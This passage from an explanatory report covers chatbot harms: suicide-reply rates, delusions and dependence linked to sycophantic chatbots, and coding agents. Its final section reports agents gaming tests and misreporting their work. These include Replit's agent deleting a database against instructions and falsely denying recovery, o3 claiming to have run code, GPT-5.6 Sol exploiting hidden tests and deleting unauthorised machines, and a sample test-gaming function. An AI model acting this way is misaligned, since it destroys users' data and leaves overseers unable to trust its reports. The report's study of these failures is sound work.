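| Harm per exposure | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.56 |

Every count in the table rises, but the estimated chance of a bad reply nearly halves. Mengesha and colleagues classify this combination as "mitigating", meaning that exposure is growing while each exposure becomes less harmful. The name can mislead, since by their estimates 1.6 million more conversations got a bad reply in 2025 than in 2024.

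They are only moderately confident in the classification. As a rough guess, they assumed that each harm estimate could be off by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then drew many random values within those margins. The simulation gave a weight of 58.6 per cent to "mitigating", 31.6 per cent to "unclassifiable" and 9.8 per cent to "escalating", which means that harm per exposure is rising.

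A more serious weakness of the harm estimate is that OpenAI chose its test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies. It cautions that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic, so the true number of bad replies in both years could be far below the millions in the table. If the tests overstated the failure rate tenfold in both years, there would have been 240,000 bad conversations in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025. The trend would be the same, which is why the researchers trust trends more than totals. But the trend is reliable only if the tests overstate the failure rate by the same factor each year, and models might improve faster or more slowly on hard test cases than in everyday use.

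A regulator who saw only annual totals would also not know when the weekly number of bad conversations had changed. On the researchers' assumptions, American users had about 31,000 bad conversations a week in January 2024. That number would have passed 100,000 by July 2025 and fallen to about 29,000 by December, when there were seven times as many users as in January 2024. The total for 2025 still rose because the improvement came late in the year.

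### Tests of whether the corrections worked

The evidence for the fall in bad replies comes from OpenAI's own tests of the October update. The table gives the results for three kinds of difficult conversation. The first column of results compares the update with the GPT-5 version of 15 August in real traffic. The second shows how clinicians rated the update's replies against GPT-4o's. The third gives the share of replies that an automated grader rated acceptable on test sets of more than 1,000 conversations each.

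| Topic | Fall in faulty replies, real traffic | Fall in undesired replies, clinicians | Acceptable replies, earlier GPT-5 to update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

All three methods point to an improvement. The clinicians' ratings are particularly useful because people outside the company made them, and they show a smaller improvement than the automated scores. On suicide and self-harm, the clinicians found about half as many undesired replies as they had from GPT-4o. If GPT-4o failed 60 per cent of the time, as Mengesha and colleagues assume, a reduction of that size would leave a failure rate of about 29 per cent, well above the 8 per cent they use for late 2025. That would raise the December estimate from 29,000 bad conversations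 a week to about 105,000. Neither figure is exact because the test sets differ, but the size of the improvement depends on who grades the replies. The clinicians themselves agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

Developers should test long conversations separately, because both teenagers had talked to a chatbot for months. The Raines allege that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o's safety almost entirely with isolated prompts. OpenAI has since built a test from long conversations based on real situations, choosing ones in which models were likely to fail. It estimates that its latest models stayed more than 95 per cent reliable in them. Developers could have run such a test before release, since they didn't have to wait for a death to learn that people hold long conversations, although real logs helped them find where those conversations go wrong.

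A newer lawsuit concerns a death after these changes. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide on 22 April 2026. His parents allege that he had asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days earlier and that nobody alerted them, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). Even if the allegations are true, one case cannot show that the overall rate of bad replies failed to fall, because a lower rate across hundreds of millions of users still leaves many failures. But it would show that a parent in 2026 could still be as unaware of such a conversation as the Raines had been a year earlier.

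### Whether a chatbot caused a death

OpenAI's tests grade the chatbot's replies but do not track whether users called a helpline, felt better or hurt themselves. There is therefore reasonably good evidence that developers can find unsafe replies and make them rarer, but very little evidence of how many deaths those replies have caused or the corrections have prevented.

When someone dies by suicide, the logs record what the chatbot wrote and when, but not what the person would have done without it. A plaintiff can cite replies that encouraged secrecy, and a company can cite earlier suicidal thoughts and advice that the person ignored. Garcia's settlement left that dispute unresolved. A court could eventually find OpenAI liable for Adam Raine's death, but that verdict would not establish how often chatbots contribute to suicide.

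Population figures don't settle the question either. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. According to figures used by Mengesha and colleagues, ChatGPT had roughly 150 million weekly users in the United States at the end of 2025. If those users died by suicide at the national rate, there would be about 21,000 deaths a year among them even if ChatGPT had no effect. Many of these people would have used ChatGPT shortly before they died, and some would have discussed their distress with it. We should therefore expect to find such conversations on the phones of some people who died by suicide, even if the chatbot were harmless.

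The same arithmetic means that a real effect could go unnoticed. If ChatGPT raised the suicide rate among its users by 1 per cent, about 210 more people would die each year. A yearly total of 21,000 deaths varies by chance by about 145 in either direction (the square root of the total), and changes in the economy or in access to treatment can move it further. An extra 210 deaths would not stand out from this variation, and neither would 210 fewer if the chatbot persuaded more people to seek help than it harmed.

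A/B tests of different model versions would be more informative. But deaths are so rare that even a very large trial might show no clear difference, and no one could ethically give people in crisis a version believed to be dangerous. Researchers would probably have to measure something more common, such as whether users contacted a crisis line or still had suicidal thoughts a week later.

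## Delusions and emotional dependence among chatbot users

A delusion is a false belief that someone holds firmly despite clear evidence against it. In psychosis, a person loses contact with reality through delusions, hallucinations or both. The press uses "AI psychosis" for delusions that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use, but the literature review *The Parallel Consultation* points out that this is not an established diagnosis. Emotional dependence on a chatbot means feeling that one needs it and becoming distressed without it. The Setzer and Raine families found the chatbot conversations because they had reason to look after a death. Someone who is becoming deluded or dependent may talk to a chatbot for months before anyone has a reason to check.

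### How the reports surfaced

According to PsyPost, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a professor at Aarhus University in Denmark who works in psychiatry, argued in an August 2023 editorial that talking to something that seems alive, while knowing it is a machine, could set off psychosis in predisposed people, especially if the chatbot confirmed far-fetched ideas. He had no verified cases, so he invented examples, such as a user who thinks a foreign intelligence agency is spying on him through the chatbot. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* reports that users, and especially their relatives, then wrote to him about real cases.

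Most of the public learned of the problem from journalists. Rolling Stone, Futurism and The New York Times published investigations in the spring and summer of 2025. In August the Wall Street Journal described a 56-year-old man in Connecticut whose ordinary use of ChatGPT became delusional within months, with fatal consequences. Augustin (2025) notes in *KI-assoziierte Psychose* that the man had a history of harmful drinking and a suicide attempt, and that ChatGPT had told him he was right to feel watched.

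The Human Line Project, a support group, collected almost 300 cases, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), which also cites press reports linking serious cases to at least 14 deaths and five wrongful-death lawsuits. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* mentions a forensic psychiatrist in California who in one year evaluated about 30 people charged with violent felonies. In two of those cases, chatbot use had intensified delusions before the crime. OpenAI acknowledged in July 2025 that ChatGPT had caused mental health problems, according to a critical article in Psychiatric Times (2025). That October, the company published estimates of how many users were in crisis.

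Each channel supplied a different kind of evidence:

| Channel | Date | What it could establish | What it could not establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Østergaard's editorial | August 2023 | A plausible risk to look for | That it had happened to anyone |
| Letters and forum posts | 2023 onwards | That users and relatives suspected chatbots | A diagnosis |
| Press investigations | Spring and summer 2025 | The course of single cases, sometimes from transcripts | How common they were |
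| Human Line Project | 2025 | That hundreds of people had similar stories | A rate, since nobody knows how many users would have come forward |
| Clinicians' counts | 2025–2026 | Symptoms and medical history | How often it happens outside their clinics |
| Lawsuits | 2025 onwards | What the chatbot wrote and sometimes what the company knew | How often other users have the same experience |
| OpenAI's statements | July and October 2025 | Signs of crisis across all its traffic | Who was ill, and why |
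| Health-record studies | 2026 | Cases among a known number of patients | Cases that no clinician wrote down |

Some clinicians had recorded cases well before the press took an interest. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) identified 28 patients in the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. The notes for 24 of them date from after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, but the other four cases were recorded earlier, about a year before the investigations. Each probably looked like an isolated case, and nobody was collecting such cases. As late as October 2025, an article in Psychiatric Times reported no known systematic monitoring of harms from chatbots.

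### How a conversation could feed a delusion

Østergaard's editorial *Chatbots and delusions* describes a process in which a user prone to psychosis mentions a slightly improbable idea and the chatbot, which tends to flatter users and confirm what they say, supports it. The user then returns with a bolder version, and the chatbot supports that too.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling* argues that even a rational user can be drawn into a delusion. It uses a mathematical model of a user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. As a simpler example with invented numbers, suppose a user thinks a theory has a 1 per cent chance of being true, and assumes that the chatbot is four times as likely to agree with a true theory as with a false one. If the user counts each agreement as new evidence, each one multiplies the odds by four. The odds start at 1 to 99, and after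 five agreements they are 1,024 to 99, a probability of 91 per cent. But if the chatbot agrees with everything, its agreement is no evidence at all. One remedy the paper considers is to force chatbots to be truthful, but this may not be enough, because a chatbot could still choose true facts that suit the user's theory.

Long conversations give this many chances to happen. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines about 391,000 messages from 19 users, an average of more than 20,000 each. About half of the logs contained new pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half contained discussions of whether the AI was sentient. The median conversation had 14 messages, but the mean works out to 82, so a minority of very long conversations must account for many of the messages.

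A chatbot's agreement with a user accumulates because the language model writes each reply by continuing the conversation so far, including its own earlier praise of the user's theory. If the product also stores facts about the user between conversations, a new chat may start from the same theory. *The Parallel Consultation* describes a proposed "amplification spiral", in which a chatbot imitates the user's language, personalises its answers and flatters the user, and so helps elaborate the delusion.

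Meanwhile, the user may hear less from people who would disagree. A friend who listens to the same theory every night will probably object at some point, or at least end the conversation. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on how risk develops over time, lists disrupted sleep and withdrawal from human contact among the less obvious harms of chatbot use, and warns that they may come before a crisis. It describes some users drifting towards delusion over days or weeks, rarely with a single tipping point.

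Østergaard explored a related idea, that chatbots might worsen mania, by pretending to ChatGPT that he was in an elated state. The chatbot praised his energy, followed his jumps between topics and helped him pitch a cryptocurrency tied to the positions of the planets. When he revealed what he was doing, it described the risks accurately. He wondered whether chatbots could assess such risks in the background and adjust their tone. This was a single conversation, and he acknowledges that he may have steered the chatbot's responses.

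*DelusionEval* (2026) tests this more systematically. Like Williams and colleagues, its researchers had newer models continue old conversations, using 677 chat histories from 18 users who reported delusional spirals. Another language model then checked the replies for 16 kinds of behaviour associated with the spirals. Current chatbots still showed such behaviours. Because each new model continues a conversation that an older model helped to create, the method tests whether the new model will help a user out of a spiral, and is weaker evidence of whether it would have let the spiral develop. Even so, developers can run the test before releasing a model, which would not be possible without records of earlier harm.

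### Whether the illness came first

Someone who is becoming psychotic may turn to a chatbot because of the illness. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* reports that people in the early stages of a first episode often type their delusional ideas into search engines, and they can now use a chatbot instead. Some chatbot users would also develop psychosis by coincidence, because of their age. The Eisenberg Family Depression Center at the University of Michigan cites survey data in which 22 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 21 used generative AI for mental health advice, and these are the peak years for the onset of psychosis. Under either explanation, the delusions recorded in chatbot logs would have developed anyway.

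*Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) analyses 952 responses to a July 2025 survey of Americans aged 18 to 25. Those with high scores on a screening questionnaire for psychosis risk were no more likely than others to have tried generative AI. Among those who had tried it, 22 per cent of the high scorers used chatbots several times a day, compared with 9.9 per cent of the rest. Depending on the question, between 13.3 and 30.7 per cent of the high scorers reported delusion-related experiences with AI. Because the survey took place at one point in time, it cannot show whether heavy use led to the symptoms or the symptoms led to heavy use.

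Individual cases give mixed evidence on whether chatbots cause delusions. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a man who used a chatbot to make sense of his psychedelic experiences. The chatbot reframed his symptoms as a spiritual awakening, but the paper's title attributes his psychosis to the drugs. Becker's Behavioral Health reports that a Vanderbilt psychologist had seen seven patients in a year, some with no earlier mental illness, whose delusions escalated after sustained conversations with AI.

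The Vanderbilt records study has the best comparison groups so far. Bergson and colleagues searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 on 215,712 people receiving mental health care for mentions of AI in patients with a psychotic disorder. They found 28 patients whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis, 17 who used AI for ordinary purposes such as recipes, and 28 who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. In the first group, 61 per cent were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18 per cent in the second and 29 per cent in the third.

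Of these 28 first-episode patients, 25 had a history of taking psychiatric medication. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and had brought on new ones in a previously healthy person in only three. In six others, AI had become the object of the delusion. This suggests an intermediate explanation, in which chatbots mostly worsen an illness that is already developing. But clinicians may also ask more questions at a first episode, when the patient's relatives are still looking for a cause.

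The timing of the cases is weak evidence that GPT-4o in particular was responsible. The months after its release make up about 57 per cent of the study period but contain 86 per cent of the cases. Over the same months, however, many more people began using chatbots, and clinicians became more likely to ask about them. Likewise, 81 per cent of the chats in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* were with GPT-4o, but it was ChatGPT's default model for much of the time. The researchers also could not identify which model nine of their 19 participants had used.

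The records also don't give a reliable rate. The 28 patients are 0.013 per cent of those receiving mental health care at Vanderbilt. A Danish study led by Østergaard found possible harm from chatbots in 38 of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, or 0.07 per cent, but it also counted problems such as suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. In Aarhus University's *New research*, he says there are many more cases than these, and attributes part of the rise in mentions to growing awareness among staff. Bergson and colleagues say their figure converges with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 per cent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is hard to accept, because their figure counts patients whose notes mention chatbots over more than three years, while OpenAI's counts users with warning signs in a single week.

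Better evidence could distinguish between these explanations. Bergson and colleagues call for studies that follow patients over time and include their chat logs. Dated logs would show whether a delusion first appeared in the user's messages or the chatbot's, and whether the user became more certain after the chatbot agreed. Researchers could also follow young people at high risk, measuring their symptoms before they become heavy chatbot users.

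Replacing a model with a less flattering one offers another way to test whether flattering answers make people ill. If they do, first episodes among users should become rarer after the change. If people merely bring their illness to the chatbot, the number of first episodes should stay about the same, although the conversations would change. The switch to GPT-5 as the default in August 2025 would be a better test than the final removal of GPT-4o, because few people were still using GPT-4o by then.

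Researchers cannot ethically try to make volunteers psychotic, but they can measure smaller changes in the volunteers' thoughts, mood and brain activity, as Østergaard proposes. He says he is "quite certain" that chatbots can cause delusions, but that his opinion is uninteresting until someone tests it.

### What a developer can find in its logs

A developer can look for conversations that are going wrong without settling the causal dispute. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations from Anthropic, looked for "disempowerment", defined as AI distorting a user's picture of reality, value judgements or actions. It rated 0.076 per cent of conversations as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and found evidence of actual distortion in 0.048 per cent (95 per cent interval 0.045 to 0.052). On a service with 100 million conversations a day, these rates would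 mean about 76,000 and 48,000 conversations a day. Software development made up about 40 per cent of use but carried minimal risk, so the rates in more personal areas must be higher than the average.

These distortions are a broader category than delusions and include beliefs that are not psychotic, such as a false belief about a business plan. The researchers found no case in which a chatbot had demonstrably distorted a user's value judgement, although many conversations had the potential for it. Such distortion may be rare, or people may seldom tell a chatbot that it has changed what they care about. Emotional dependence is hard to observe for the same reason.

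### Why dependence is harder to notice

A person with delusions may make strange claims that alarm their family. Emotional dependence seldom produces such an obvious sign, because it develops gradually through ordinary use, with no clear point at which a habit becomes a need. The user often welcomes it, and a developer who tracks engagement will interpret it as customer satisfaction.

Even users who recognise the problem may not treat it as something to report. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) examines how people describe their relationships with AI companions. They tended to become dependent after disclosing their problems and receiving support. One participant was sad to be confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". Her use of the chatbot was a sign of her loneliness but also relieved it, so it is hard for her or anyone else to judge whether she would be better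 off without it.

The largest early experiment on dependence was a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or freely chosen).

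Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did time spent with other people. The study had no group that went without a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out other causes, such as the holidays. People who talked to the chatbot longer each day ended up lonelier and less sociable, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. The regression coefficient for daily time was largest for dependence, at 0.10, compared with 0.03 for loneliness. But people chose how long to talk, so longer use may not have caused these differences. The analysis adjusted for their loneliness at the start, which removes only part of this problem. Someone whose relationship ended in the third week, for example, might have become lonelier and talked more for that reason.

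The randomised comparisons are more trustworthy. At equal daily use, people who typed were more dependent than those who used either voice, although the advantages of voice faded with heavy use. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own. Among heavy users, non-personal topics were associated with more dependence. A developer who searched only for emotional conversations could therefore miss many dependent users. Voice also made people talk longer, 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice compared with 4.4 with text. The main analysis holds daily time constant, so it leaves out any harm that voice does by keeping people talking.

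Fang and colleagues and OpenAI's researchers also ran automated classifiers over the messages to detect signs such as users seeking support or trying to relieve loneliness. These signs were most common in text conversations. Classifiers can find such messages on a scale no survey could match, but the messages don't reliably identify dependent users, because someone who writes them may be coping well and a dependent user may write about unrelated subjects, such as history.

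The trial probably provides little evidence about the most dependent users. Participants spent an average of 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28. Participants' dependence after the first week averaged 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, close to the minimum. The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, which did include people without a chatbot, likewise found only small changes.

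*Living with AI Companions* (2026) covers a longer period and studies people who had sought out a companion. Its researchers surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, and reduced contact with other people accounted for the link. The main weakness is that 743 users did not return, and they may have been doing much better or much worse than those who did. The researchers applied a standard correction for dropout, but the correction depends on assumptions about the missing people. They also did not assign anyone to use a companion, so an unmeasured change, such as an illness, could have reduced both well-being and social contact.

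### What happened when OpenAI removed GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5, but restored it for paying subscribers after strong protests (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it did so. The company said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that its newer models offered more of the warmth people had missed. It acknowledged that losing GPT-4o would frustrate some users, but did not mention delusions or dependence.

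ChatGPT has about 800 million weekly users, so 0.1 per cent of them could still be several hundred thousand people. Some organised under the hashtag #keep4o. A petition to bring back ChatGPT-4o had almost 21,000 signatures just after its removal, according to TechRadar's *'I'm grieving': OpenAI has switched off ChatGPT-4o*. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported plans for street protests in early February, including at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco.

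Others tried to keep the model by building their own versions of it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that OpenAI still let software developers use the basic GPT-4o, but that fans found it a poor copy of the more talkative version they knew. A dependent user who builds a private replacement may lose whatever safeguards and monitoring the app provided.

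It is unclear how many of these people were dependent. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from the week of the August removal. The Free Press Journal reports that over 33 per cent described the chatbot as more than a tool and 22 per cent as a companion. People who felt strongly were more likely to post, so these percentages don't apply to GPT-4o's users in general. The #keep4o community rejects the idea that its members are ill. Its press release accuses the industry of treating their grief as "AI psychosis" to justify removing a model that OpenAI had marketed as a companion. Missing a product is not a delusion, and some users had practical reasons for missing GPT-4o, such as creative work built around its style.

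Their distress was nevertheless a harm caused by the removal, and it fell on the people most attached to the model. In August it also led OpenAI to reverse its decision, which kept GPT-4o available to subscribers for about six more months. Anyone the model was harming during that time may have been among those who had asked for it back. OpenAI gave 15 days' notice of the final retirement. A longer transition might have been gentler, but it would also have prolonged any harm from the model.

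### Delusion and dependence on the four properties

| Property | Delusions | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Detection latency | Over a year: clinicians recorded cases before May 2024, and OpenAI acknowledged a problem in July 2025 | Probably longer, with no clear date from which to count |
| Visibility | Poor for the user, who believes the idea, but better for relatives once behaviour changes | Poor for everyone, since the user often welcomes it and relatives may notice only more time on the phone |
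| Attributability | Good for what the chatbot wrote, if the logs survive; poor for whether it caused the illness | Poor for any one person; trials can compare averages between designs |
| Reversibility | Developers can change the replies and doctors can treat the illness, but nobody can undo a death | Developers can change or remove the model, but this may hurt the dependent user |

Delusions are therefore the better candidate for correction after release, although the first correction came late. Developers can now use records of past delusional spirals to test for specific behaviour, without waiting for new victims. Østergaard wants governments to require "psychological safety tests" before a chatbot reaches the market.

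A short test of replies is unlikely to be enough for dependence, because replies can be kind and accurate even when someone is getting a hundred of them a day. Developers would have to follow users for months, compare them with people who use a different design or no chatbot, and ask about their lives outside the app. They would also need to learn how to end a dependence safely once they find it. People who have stopped using chatbots may be able to help. In the follow-up survey, 108 of the 439 Character.AI users said they no longer used chatbots, although some may never have been dependent.

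## Fabricated actions and test gaming by coding assistants

People who are becoming deluded or dependent have difficulty noticing it. Programmers who use coding assistants, AI tools that write and change software, should notice problems much more easily because they can run the code and see whether it works. But many assistants now work as agents that edit files and run commands on their own, then report what they have done, and those reports may be false.

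A fabricated action is a model's claim to have done something, such as run a test, that it did not do. Test gaming is making a check pass without doing the work that the check exists to verify. Suppose a programmer wants a function that recognises leap years and supplies two tests, one for 2024 and one for 2023. An assistant could return this:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year == 2024

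assert is_leap(2024) == True
assert is_leap(2023) == False
```

Both tests pass, although the function gives the wrong answer for every leap year except 2024. Testing it with 2028 would reveal the error. An assistant that got the calendar rule slightly wrong might return `year % 4 == 0`, which also passes both tests and will next fail in 2100, a year without a leap day. Passing the tests therefore doesn't show whether the code is correct, mistaken or written to game them.

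*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewarding coding agents in training, calls code like this visible-test overfitting. It separately lists test-oracle tampering, in which the agent changes the tests or their expected results. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, separates gaming from two reporting faults. One is a claim that the tests pass when the record contains no passing run, which is a fabricated action. The other is a new test that passes whatever the code does.

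### Two cases from 2025

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit, a service that builds software from chat instructions. He had told its agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The agent deleted his production database, which held thousands of entries of live data. When Lemkin pressed it, it replied that it had "panicked" and run database commands without permission, Tom's Hardware reports.

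The agent also falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit could not roll back databases. In a post of 18 July, reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked. According to Fortune (2025), he suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, promised a refund and said the company had backups.

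The deletion was obvious. The agent also said the data could not be recovered, and Lemkin discovered that this was false only because the data came back. A more trusting user might have given up on recovering it. Even after the claim was corrected, California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* still stated that Lemkin had no way to roll back the changes.

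A few months earlier, the research group Transluce had tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model and found that it often claimed to have run code, though it had no tool for doing so, and defended the claim when challenged. Some users noticed similar behaviour soon after release. *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, by thezvi, quotes Peter Wildeford, who complained after a few days of using o3 that it tried to "sneak fabricated info" into his email drafts. He could catch this because he knew what the emails should contain. The Decoder reported that o3 also gamed METR's tests, which evaluate frontier models, in about 1 to 2 per cent of cases.

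### How newer models behave

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on its attempt to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that the evaluation uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

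The result depends on how METR scores those runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. Excluding the runs with detected cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Even the lowest figure assumes METR caught the cheating, because an undetected cheat counts as a success. METR also warns that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate on its tasks may not apply to ordinary programming.

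OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports mixed results on behaviour closer to everyday use. OpenAI had Sol continue real ChatGPT conversations, the method that Williams and colleagues tested, and forecast about 30 per cent fewer cases of misrepresented work than with GPT-5.5. But in a similar simulation of coding inside OpenAI, Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Monitoring of real internal use showed an increase of about the same size. OpenAI says the absolute rates remain low, and suspects that Sol's greater persistence at high effort settings partly explains the increase.

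In one internal case, Sol edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, a claim OpenAI's monitor concluded was knowingly false. When challenged, Sol found that the script had simply assigned the expected answer. In another internal case, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). Sol could not find them, so it chose three others and ran the clean-up on those. It stopped when the user objected, but may have destroyed unsaved work.

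Other companies' agents game tests too. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where cheating was easy, for instance by editing the test files. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code explicitly gamed the tests, and these two and Google's Gemini CLI all showed misaligned behaviour. The study shows what the agents will do given the opportunity, but not how often they do it in a normal project.

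### Whether developers notice

The most direct way to test whether reviewers catch gamed tests would be to plant some in ordinary code and count how many reviewers notice. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on AI-written code. Researchers have mostly measured whether people look at the code and how much they write about it.

On most shared projects, a programmer submits changes as a pull request, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main code. In the survey *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), most of the 239 practitioners said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones. Yet they described much the same range of checks for both. If their answers match their behaviour, lower trust alone doesn't lead reviewers to check in new ways.

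Many AI-written changes get no human scrutiny. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub receive no review, and that AI agents dominate the reviews that take place. Most pull requests that combine human and AI work also close without an explicit review, according to *On Autopilot?* (2026). In that study, contributors with little stake in the existing code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. These contributors may be the least likely to notice when an assistant has misunderstood the project.

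Human review of code is more common at organisations that develop AI, but reviewers there are commenting less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. A human other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without detectable AI use. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with detectable AI use. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 per cent of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46 per cent for other changes.

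This may still be compatible with two other studies that found more review activity on AI code, because they counted activity per conversation or per pull request. Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review with AI code than with human code, according to the summary in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than human ones, although those from all five merged faster. Reviewers could write more about each AI change they discuss while leaving more changes unread, and a long change can attract more comments in total but fewer per line. These counts also don't measure whether reviewers spotted gamed tests.

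*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) offers indirect evidence that programmers can misjudge what AI does for them. In this trial, 16 developers completed 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. Afterwards they believed it had saved them 20 per cent, but tasks with AI had taken 19 per cent longer. The developers had reported the time for each task themselves, but they could not see how long the same task would have taken without AI.

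The slowdown is probably out of date. METR, which ran the trial, began a second one in August 2025 and found signs of a speed-up (METR, 2026). Tasks with AI took 18 per cent less time for ten returning developers (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and 4 per cent less for 47 new ones (15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speed-up, since 30 to 50 per cent of developers said they had left out tasks they did not want to do without AI. The first trial is a reason not to rely on developers' general impression that the tools work well, but estimating time saved is a different skill from spotting a fake test, and the trial did not measure how many false claims developers miss.

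### What a flat revert rate cannot show

If assistants were putting a lot of bad code into products, engineers might undo more of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this happened at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored, and output per active developer had roughly doubled.

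| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 91% | 85% |
| Reviewed by at least one human | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a human-written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The researchers found that AI-authored pull requests were about as likely to merge as others, after controlling for author, month and size. But merging depends on review, and the review process had changed. Each reviewer's load had doubled, and reviewers handled most of the extra demand by approving pull requests without comment.

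Reverts, which undo an earlier change, are better evidence because they happen after merging. Their share of all pull requests fell slightly. Developers also opened no more bug fixes than new features in the week or two after an AI-authored change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but accept that they cannot rule out problems that take longer to appear. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, though, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, and the data don't show whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones.

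Engineers revert a change only if someone notices a fault, and test gaming can remove the warning that would have alerted them. Suppose a company merges 10,000 pull requests a month and engineers revert 100 that cause crashes, a revert rate of 1 per cent. If the number of gamed tests rises from 10 to 200 and nobody notices, the rate stays at 1 per cent. A low revert rate suggests that few changes cause crashes, but it is little evidence about faults that leave the software running.

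### Failures that nothing announces

A crash or an empty database is easy to notice, but a weakened test hides a fault because the programmer sees a pass where there should have been a failure. A hidden fallback can also conceal a fault. For example, an assistant might write a program that fetches exchange rates and, when the connection fails, uses an old rate without reporting an error. Customers would receive plausible but wrong prices until somebody compared them with another source. Such a fault could go undetected indefinitely, since its discovery may depend on an unrelated accident or audit.

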